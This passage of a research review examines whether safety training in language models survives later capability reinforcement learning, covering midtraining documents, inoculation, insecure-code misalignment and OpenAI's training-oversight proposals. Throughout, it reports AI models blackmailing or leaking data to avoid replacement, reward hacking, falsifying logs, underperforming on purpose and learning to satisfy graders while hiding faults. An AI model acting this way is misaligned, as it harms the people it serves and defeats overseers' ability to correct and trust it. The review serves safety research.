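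Tice and colleagues didn't use RL with verifiable rewards or any reasoning training, so their results can't show whether the effect survives either kind of training. They also found that the documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

Midtraining can also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this using model specs, which are documents describing how a developer wants its models to behave. They wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one based them on affordability and the other on American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents discussing each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec went on to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the other became more pro-American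 in its political opinions.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment, a more serious problem in which an AI agent harms people to protect itself or its goals. In these tests, the model works as a company's email agent, learns that it may be replaced, and has a chance to leak data or endanger an employee. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. The later fine-tuning used only single-turn conversations, with no tools or long email threads.

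Using both the documents and the fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Neither step alone reduced it nearly as much. Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning about the spec, a strong comparison method, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B also needed about 40 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach the same result.

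The advantage shrank with more fine-tuning. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misalignment whether or not it had read the documents. The test can't distinguish between two models that both score near zero, so the documents might still have made a difference in harder situations. Li and colleagues say this might mean the method doesn't scale with heavy reasoning training. Their later training was SFT towards the same values as the documents, so it didn't work against those values.

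### Persistence through Anthropic's RL

Kutasov and colleagues come closest to showing that early teaching lasts. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's equivalent of a model spec) and on fictional stories about AIs acting well. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and some included the character's reasoning as it handled criticism or set limits. Although none of the stories targeted blackmail, the blackmail rate in a staged test fell from 65% to 19%.

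To test whether the effect would last, researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One received only generic SFT, while the other three were trained on the constitutional documents and then given different kinds of SFT. All four then went through the same RL. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, the versions that started out more aligned "maintained that lead over the run".

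However, Kutasov and colleagues chose RL environments that target harmlessness for this experiment, because these seemed most likely to reduce misalignment. Even the version without documents improved. The experiment therefore shows that further safety training doesn't undo earlier safety training, but not what happens under long RL on code and maths, where the reward has nothing to do with harm.

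The same limitation weakens their explanation of why Claude 4 models blackmailed people. They considered three possible causes: rewards that accidentally encouraged the behaviour, harmful side effects of other training such as capability training, and gaps in the safety training. They settled on the gaps, partly because alignment kept improving during RL. But that RL used harmlessness tasks, so it can't rule out capability training as a cause. Their other experiments show that better safety data fixes the problem, but not what caused it.

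They write that their methods "are not a replacement for good RL training", and they don't believe the methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

Anthropic's released models are broader evidence, because they also go through capability training. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of attempts in one version of the blackmail evaluation, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. Part of the improvement came from training Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the evaluation, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Anthropic didn't train the later models on those scenarios, so their scores are better evidence that broad values survive a full training run. But Anthropic also improved its safety data and RL environments at the same time, and the later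 models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the evaluation.

### OpenAI's replication and the reply

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained models on documents about AI behaviour before capability RL. The researchers made three versions of a base model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about misbehaving AIs, and the third on neither. Each version then went through SFT and outcome-based RL on maths, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or added to the effect of the documents. The three finished models were about equally capable.

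On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model trained on the good documents did best, followed by the model trained on no such documents, then the one trained on the bad documents. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three models scored much higher than the original models. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The pattern did not hold in tests that resembled the documents less. OpenAI ran seven chat evaluations, including one that measured deception in real ChatGPT conversations and one that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail. On five of them, the models trained on good and bad documents scored about the same. Training on good documents led to better results on the blackmail test, while training on bad documents led to better results on a benchmark about concern for human wellbeing. In agent tests for scheming and for cheating on impossible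 coding tasks, the three models' average scores were not significantly different. OpenAI concluded that the effects of this midtraining tend to disappear after reasoning training and don't extend to realistic settings.

A co-author of the original study replied with a more favourable reading. He pointed out that differences persisted through the RL on the multiple-choice questions and in various chat settings, though not uniformly in the agent tests. Models trained on the documents did better in some of the scheming scenarios that the documents covered more directly. He also said his group had made the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and that an improved one could work much better for agents.

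The two readings rest on the same results but use different comparisons. OpenAI mainly compared the good documents with the bad ones to see whether their content mattered, and outside the multiple-choice questions it mostly didn't. The reply gives more weight to the comparison with a model that had read no documents. By that measure, both kinds of document helped in chat, where models that had read either kind scored at least as well as the model that had read none on every evaluation. The reply accepts that bad documents mostly helped as much as good ones, and infers that the documents made the idea of alignment more salient to the model without giving the model a particular character.

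The comparison with no documents is the right one for a developer deciding whether to add such documents, and it gives a modest reason to add them. The comparison between good and bad documents is more relevant to whether early values survive. If stories about treacherous AIs help as much as stories about honest ones, the model isn't keeping the values in the stories. OpenAI also notes that reading about alignment might make a model better at noticing alignment tests, which would improve its scores without making it safer. The researchers didn't control for this.

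Scores on the chat evaluations, apart from blackmail, improved during capability RL, even though it included no safety tasks. Scores on the multiple-choice questions stayed level or fell slightly in two of the three runs. The starting models had no refusal training to lose, but the results are still evidence against the idea that capability RL makes a model worse in every respect. The earlier findings on o3 make these results harder to interpret, because reasoning about tests grew during the same kind of training.

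### A few examples that point the other way

Some mistakes in real post-training data reward behaviour that the developer doesn't want. Baines and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact, tested how well midtraining withstands such mistakes. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk could pick the cheapest crew, or it could follow a charter that bases the choice on skill and turn order and never mentions cost. The fictional setting limits the influence of what the model learned in pretraining.

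Researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow a charter, and another copy on documents about clerks who maximize profit. After instruction tuning, each copy trained on 8,192 example crew assignments. In the main condition, both motives led to the same choice in every example, so the examples taught the task without favouring a motive. The test used cases where the two motives led to choosing different crews. In a second condition, 164 of the training examples (2%) favoured the motive opposite to the one in the documents.

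| Motive in the documents | Later examples | Choices that followed the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Follow the charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Maximize profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Maximize profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

When the later examples were ambiguous, the documents determined what the model did, which agrees with the cheese experiment. But 164 contrary examples were enough to outweigh 190 million tokens of documents. The pattern held in two smaller Gemma models, and across the range Baines and colleagues tested, the mix of later examples mattered more than the amount of midtraining. The ambiguous examples contain no information about motive, so the 164 contrary ones were the model's only direct evidence about which motive to act on. But the effect of the documents weakened even when there were equal numbers of examples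 for each motive.

The model trained on contrary examples also became sensitive to price. The charter's crew cost, on average, about one and a half times as much as the cheapest. When Baines and colleagues varied this premium, the model trained with 2% contrary examples chose the charter's crew less often as the premium rose, while the model trained on ambiguous examples kept choosing it.

Chat tests detected none of this. The model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time recalled its clauses about equally well, and both claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit.

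The share of contrary examples isn't unrealistic, since about 1.2% of the supervised examples in Khalifa and colleagues' number-puzzle experiment were cheats.

Baines and colleagues then replaced the supervised examples with RL on the same ambiguous task, using Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They trained the documents into the base version and added the resulting weight changes to the public assistant version. With supervised examples, the charter documents gave a gain of 34% over a control model. With RL and no written reasoning, the gain was 8%, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew, even though the profit motive earned no more reward than the other motive.

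One possible reason is that outcome-based RL favours whichever method succeeds more reliably. The charter requires several comparisons in a fixed order, and a model that can't reason in writing will sometimes get them wrong, while finding the lowest price is easy. If following the charter gives the right answer 90% of the time and picking the cheapest crew gives it 99% of the time, then with $\beta=0.05$ the reweighting formula multiplies the odds in favour of the cheapest crew by $\exp(0.09/0.05)\approx 6$. RL could therefore wear away a motive without any cheating, because acting on it is harder.

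When Baines and colleagues let the model reason in writing, the documents produced a moderate gain before RL, and 256 steps of RL reduced it only slightly. This is a better result for midtraining, and it matters because frontier models also reason before they act. But the model often used the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was ignoring rules or had forgotten some of them.

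Midtraining also did little to teach rules that the later examples didn't demonstrate. When those examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model without the documents. The larger Gemma model rose only from 26% to 37%. The documents included worked examples of those two clauses, and the gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples with descriptions. In a second setting, a made-up dialect of Python, the models followed the undemonstrated rules less as fine-tuning went on. This matters because developers want midtraining mainly for situations they can't demonstrate.

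These experiments mostly used one run per condition, and the post-training was much lighter than a commercial developer's. Baines and colleagues also expect frontier developers to have better methods than the public ones copied in these experiments. Anthropic combines its documents with safety examples chosen to agree with them, which also worked best here.

### Documents as protection against reward hacking

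Midtraining might also serve the same purpose as an inoculation prompt, by teaching the model before RL that exploiting loopholes in training is acceptable. Jose and Stastny tested this by extending their experiment on impossible coding problems. They generated about 56,000 documents, some 200 million tokens, in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their environments. One was a magazine-style article about how AI safety "learned to love the hack". They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents and then ran the same RL as before.

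The documents seemed to work. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking when asked directly, when a system prompt challenged its view, and in a multi-turn debate. It also rated its own hacked answers more favourably than the original model did. But after RL, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. The average was higher with the documents on all ten measures.

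Part of the difference existed before RL. The documents alone made the model more likely to blackmail in the Monitor Disruption scenario. Even with that scenario excluded, the models trained on the documents were more misaligned. They also learned to hack sooner, but this probably doesn't explain their greater misalignment, since every run in both groups ended up hacking nearly all the time.

Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override a link between reward hacking and bad behaviour that the model had learned in pretraining, and 200 million tokens may be too few to break it. The documents may even have strengthened the link by discussing the two together so often. To test this, they wrote about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking with an unrelated preference for judging actions by their consequences. The model trained on these documents before learning to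 hack gave consequence-based reasons much more often than models that had only the documents or only the RL. So documents can steer what RL teaches when the association is new.

This conflicts with the result from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, whose documents did prevent the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny used a single open model and updated only a small set of added weights, and they acknowledge that a bigger or better-designed set of documents might work. They also started from a finished assistant, whereas midtraining normally happens before a model is trained to be an assistant.

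In the more recent *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) avoided old associations by adding an invented word, as a new token, to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, a base model with 120 billion weights. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents explaining that the new token marks a context where AIs may misbehave for research purposes, and that AIs behave well everywhere else. Then they fine-tuned it on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed the model in that context.

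Without the token in the prompt, the model trained on the broadest mix of documents gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same system prompts but no documents. On six tests of wider misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. Because both models had the same system prompts, tying the behaviour to an unusual prompt can't fully explain the drop, so the documents must have given the token a meaning. The method also reduced misalignment after RL, while letting the model learn harmless habits from the same data.

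But ordinary inoculation prompting did better on harmful advice and about as well on the wider tests. The results didn't reliably carry over to smaller and larger models in the same family, and prompts that resembled the training prompts brought some misbehaviour back. The method also relies on the developer marking the bad data with the token, so it doesn't protect a model during training that the developer doesn't control or hasn't recognized as risky.

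### Stated values and conduct

In the Arcadia and Redwood experiments, the model's stated values were a poor guide to its behavior after further training. Baines and colleagues point to a similar result in an Anthropic experiment by Qi and colleagues, in which a model trained to seek reward took destructive actions to get it but looked the same as an ordinary model in chat. This is a problem for developers because asking a model about its values is the easiest way to check whether midtraining worked.

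Li and colleagues provide evidence in the other direction, since single-turn training on a spec changed how their models behaved as agents in situations with real incentives to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution more accurately also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had absorbed some of it and weren't just reciting it. But both groups measured this link only when the later training agreed with the documents or had nothing to do with them, and neither tested it after training that rewarded the opposite.

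Kutasov and colleagues also noticed that their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, and they take it as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the Claude character. If so, part of what the model learns about Claude from documents is knowledge about someone else, which it can keep intact while its own behaviour changes.

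Behaviour in ordinary tests can also be misleading. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that described Claude as cheating for reward but didn't show how to cheat. Ordinary post-training removed the worst effects, including attempts to overwrite the tests in coding tasks. In a separate run, the models also reasoned very little about reward after helpfulness training. The researchers then trained these models in a simple environment that encouraged hacking, and the ones that had read the documents sought reward at substantially higher rates than the others. A test before that last stage would have found little difference between them.

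## Whether safety training can be done once

Good behaviour can survive one stage of training and break down in the next, as it did in the models that Hu and colleagues trained. A developer therefore has to decide when to do safety training and judge whether one round will last through the capability RL that follows.

### Four answers

A single early round of safety training might be enough, as long as RL never rewards misconduct. The reweighting formula supports this view, because under it RL does not favour unsafe behaviour that succeeds no more often than safe behaviour. The measurements mostly support it too, since RL alone lowered refusal rates in safety-tuned open models by at most a few points. Cho and colleagues come closest to holding this position. However, RL can do damage even when it doesn't reward cheating. The search agents that Yang and colleagues trained never cheated, but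 their searches became less safe anyway.

Another option is to put safety training last, so that no capability RL follows to erode it. OpenAI put part of o3's capability RL before its safety training, and the released model almost never falsified the log that the late RL checkpoint usually falsified. Training last also lets the developer do safety training on a model that already has its final abilities. But developers usually train a finished model further. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, made Olmo 3.1 by extending the RL of Olmo 3. Once a developer does that, the original safety training is no longer last, and the new RL could erode it.

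A developer could also continue safety training throughout capability RL by mixing in tasks that reward good behaviour. This should correct small losses before they build up, and it trains the model to behave well while it reasons and uses tools in the ways capability RL teaches. The *Self-Jailbreaking* results support the second point, because models needed examples of refusing while they reasoned. OpenAI's researchers make the fullest case for continued training in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*.

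The last view is that effort should go into closing loopholes. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's stated first line of defence is to avoid rewarding reward hacks. The best evidence comes from Khalifa and colleagues, who prevented cheating by cleaning the supervised data before RL. This view overlaps with the first one, because clean rewards are what would make a single round of safety training enough. But someone can want clean environments and still expect to repeat the safety training.

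### Safety training as a repair

Dubiński and colleagues tested a simple version of putting safety training last. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which makes both models broadly misaligned, and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary chats. The user messages came from an Anthropic dataset of requests for help, and GPT-4.1 wrote the replies. The researchers then asked the models the eight open questions from the earlier experiments, with and without a system prompt containing instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The prompt contains no harmful request, but it makes the conversation look more like the coding tasks from the first round of training.

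After 10,000 chats, GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers to the plain questions, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was about the same as the original model's. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, ten times the rate without it. Most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave none. A different set of benign data gave consistent results, and the pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1.

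By most standards this is a successful repair. If the 0.41% pools all three training runs, it is about ten answers out of 2,400, so the factor of ten is rather uncertain. The repair data was general chat and did not target the fault. A developer could add code-like prompts to the data, which might remove the remaining trigger, but only in contexts the developer had thought of.

The damage here came from SFT on answers the model hadn't written, so the experiment is an imperfect guide to damage from RL. Dubiński and colleagues point to a similar pattern in RL from Anthropic's reward-hacking study, where a model that had learned to hack remained misaligned in some contexts after RLHF. In some scenarios, o3 also kept reasoning about graders after alignment training.

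### Good data mixed with bad

In real training, bad examples are usually mixed with good ones. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained the same two models on single datasets that combined insecure code with the benign chats. The table gives the share of misaligned answers on the eight questions.

| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, ordinary prompts | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, ordinary prompts | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
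|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even the models trained almost entirely on insecure code showed almost no misalignment on ordinary prompts. For GPT-4o, more than quadrupling the share of insecure code barely raised the rate of misalignment under the coding prompt, and some misalignment appeared with only 5% insecure code. On some individual questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of bad data and then fell. This pattern held when the researchers trained extra models to check it.

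The trigger can also be a topic instead of a format. In another mix, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this mix gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and none when the user was bored on a road trip.

If capability RL behaves similarly, a few environments that reward cheating could leave the model with a trigger for misalignment, however much good data is mixed in. This is a problem for continued safety training, because it also mixes good data with training that may reward cheating. The two experiments together suggest that the order of training matters. Under the same coding prompt, GPT-4o was misaligned 22.3% of the time when insecure code made up a fifth of its training mix, and 0.41% of the time when it was trained on insecure code alone and then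 on benign chats.

Benign examples probably work better after the bad examples than mixed in with them because, in a mixture, the bad examples keep influencing the model until the last step. The model can then fit both kinds by learning which prompts go with which behaviour. Once the bad examples stop, training no longer rewards the model for keeping the two behaviours apart. The experiments may have used different amounts of benign data, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is large enough to favour some benign training after the bad examples end.

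### Continued safety training in RL

The benign data in these mixtures had no particular target, and the training involved no reward. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* describes a more deliberate mixture. The OpenAI researchers chose 15 traits, including honesty, openness to correction, avoiding unnecessary risk and fairness. A language model then wrote realistic conversations, each testing a trait in one of 12 domains, such as law, education and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer.

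In one example, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a visit in 50 minutes, which means changing the robots' firmware while most of them are working. A good answer suggests a workaround that leaves the firmware alone, or an update to only a small group of charging robots, with a way to undo the change. An answer that is only cautious wouldn't score well, because the criteria also reward finding a workable plan.

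The researchers trained one model with RL on 5% trait conversations and 95% standard RL data. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of compute, all of it on standard data. Without matched compute, any gain might come from extra training.

The trait-trained model did better than the other model on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health evaluations (83%), with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The evaluations were built independently of the trait data. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains were statistically significant, and so were three losses.

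In a stricter experiment, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and the model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400 against the baseline's 0.136. On a test of deception in the chain of thought, it scored 0.663 against 0.595. The 3.7-point gain on the misalignment questions from the insecure-code work could easily be due to chance. A model whose trait data excluded health and science also improved on health evaluations, so transfer worked in both directions.

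To check whether the conversations alone would have been enough, the researchers trained another model on the same 5% but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model with trait rewards improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore depended on what was rewarded. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, by contrast, documents about bad AIs often helped as much as documents about good ones.

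The trait-trained model was also less affected by a prompt to behave badly. When prompted to act as a careless medical adviser, its average score on five health and mental health evaluations fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the baseline's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. A prompt that encouraged careful advice helped both models about equally, so the training hadn't simply made the model ignore prompts.

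The researchers then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how much the models worsened in other areas. All figures are changes in a score that ranges from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Model before RL | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment questions | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |
| HealthBench, a test of medical answers | −0.35 | −0.31 |

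Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the misbehaviour spread much less in the trait-trained one. However, the comparison uses a model from before the RL stage, not the compute-matched baseline, so the protection could come from RL in general rather than from the trait training. The researchers acknowledge this and call the evidence preliminary. If long RL does make existing behaviour harder to change, it would help preserve a model's good behaviour, but it would also make any cheating the model had already learned harder to remove.

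These results are good evidence that a small amount of well-targeted safety RL is worth including. They are weaker evidence that safety training must continue, because the comparison with the baseline measures the effect of adding the 5% and doesn't show how much safety training the other 95% wore away. To choose between early, late and continued training, a developer would need to compare three runs that use the same trait data, either in one block at the start, in one block at the end or spread throughout. Each run should then go through another long stage of capability RL without trait data, to test whether the safety training lasts.

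### Could repetition teach a model to look aligned?

More safety training means more grading, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggested that a model that thinks about graders may learn to please them without changing much else. If so, each further round would remove only the faults that graders can see.

The reweighting formula shows how that would look. Suppose a model behaves well on 90% of safety prompts, shows an obvious fault on 5% and a subtle fault on the other 5%. Good behaviour always earns the reward, the obvious fault earns it 10% of the time because the grader usually catches it, and the subtle fault earns it 90% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, the effects of two rounds of safety RL are:

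| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour | 90% | 94.8% | 96.3% |
| Obvious fault | 5% | 0.9% | 0.15% |
| Subtle fault | 5% | 4.3% | 3.6% |

A test that catches only obvious faults would show more than a thirty-fold improvement in the model, but its total fault rate has fallen by less than two-thirds.

Repetition doesn't create subtle faults in this example. It would do so only if hiding a fault scored higher than behaving well, for instance if graders marked down honest reports of failure and preferred confident ones. A safety grader can therefore have loopholes, as a coding test can, and the worry that a model only looks aligned is strongest when nobody has closed them.

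One reply to the objection is that holding back safety training wouldn't avoid the problem, since o3 reasoned more and more about graders before it had any safety training. The transfer results also count against the objection, because a model that had learned only what health graders like would have little reason to cheat less on impossible coding tasks. But transfer between tests can't rule the objection out, since a reward-seeking model would also have scored well if it recognized the coding tasks as a test and guessed that the testers wanted honesty.

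Developers can also keep some evidence out of the training signal. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants a model's chain of thought hidden from automated graders. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognize tests, and to set thresholds that block further progress. These measures make it more likely that a developer would notice a model learning to perform for graders, but a threshold based on written reasoning fails if the model stops mentioning tests or graders in that reasoning.

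Outside assessors might learn more with access to checkpoints. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organizations in November 2026. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected checkpoints, training data and records of training interventions. Among other claims, they will assess whether training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but considers it weaker than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

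### What OpenAI asks for before a run continues

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. It says this documentation should ideally be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats that standard as a long-term goal because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

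Much of the proposal concerns the causes of erosion covered so far. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, reports that OpenAI wants developers to use agents to find and repair flawed RL environments, review datasets by hand, and track metagaming. It also wants them to tune graders to penalize attempts to exploit an environment. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace everything they later used a misaligned model for, such as generating data or grading answers. Otherwise the model's faults could pass into the next model through training data, even if the next model's environments were clean.

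OpenAI also wants people to be able to stop a training run. A colleague who didn't write the safety case writes a dissent looking for holes in it, and the training team has to respond. The head of safety, the chief scientist, and either the research lead or a vice-president then review the case, and each can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically. After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause in the training itself, for example by removing parts of it and comparing the results.

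The proposal covers RL training but not deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi calls the full list "a good aspirational list" but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when something prevented it. This would help detect erosion, since a model may try to exceed its limits long before it succeeds.

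OpenAI had already done something similar in August, when it held back its largest planned RL run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company meanwhile used smaller training runs to gather evidence of alignment. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also trains frontier models without live internet access because, it says, it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI therefore doesn't assume that safety training will hold during a run.

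In December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Much of the gain from capability RL comes from such techniques, so a threshold based mainly on perplexity could fail to trigger a review after capability RL, the stage most likely to need one.

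### Measuring again and training again

A developer could meet OpenAI's requirement with any of the four approaches, because the requirement is for evidence about a run, not for safety training at a particular stage. Whether developers must measure safety again after each stage of capability training is therefore a separate question from whether they must repeat the safety training.

Measuring safety again after a stage of capability training is justified if that stage can change behaviour in ways nobody can predict. Plenty of evidence suggests it can, including the decline in the search agents and the growth of metagaming in o3. Even the trait-trained model got significantly worse on three of the 53 evaluations. OpenAI could not have learned from its tests of GPT-6 Astra that GPT-6.1 Astra would be more deceptive.

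Repeating a single alignment test isn't enough. OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* reports an average correlation of only about 0.11 between different alignment evaluations across models from o3 to GPT-5.5, so a model that improves on one may well have got worse on another.

The tests also need enough samples and the right prompts. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer when the true rate is $p$, a tester needs about

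$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

answers. For the repaired GPT-4o, that is about 730 answers with the coding prompt and about 7,300 without it. Resembling the training context is worth more than a larger sample here, so a developer should include prompts taken from the RL environments themselves. The cost is mostly computing time, and a mistaken alarm costs a delay, while the measurement itself leaves the model unchanged.

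Training again does change the model, so it needs a stronger case. The developer has to believe that capability RL caused a real loss, that more safety training would repair it rather than hide it, and that the benefit would outweigh the side effects. The evidence on each point is incomplete. Open models lost few refusals from RL alone, and the repair of GPT-4o left a small trigger behind. The beneficial-trait results are encouraging, but o3's deliberate underperformance rose over a period that included its alignment training.

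Repeating safety training can also make test results less reliable. If developers train on the scenarios that exposed a fault, passing those scenarios later is weak evidence of how the model will behave in unfamiliar ones, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail evaluation. Developers therefore have to keep some tests out of training altogether, including out of any automatic step that selects training data based on failures.

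If a repeated measurement shows a loss of safety, the right response depends on the cause, which a control run on robust tasks can help identify. If the robust tasks did as much damage as the hackable ones, more safety training during the run makes sense. If only the hackable tasks did damage, adding safety data alongside them would repeat the dilution experiment. The developer would have to fix those environments first and then train the model on good behaviour, including on code and agent tasks.
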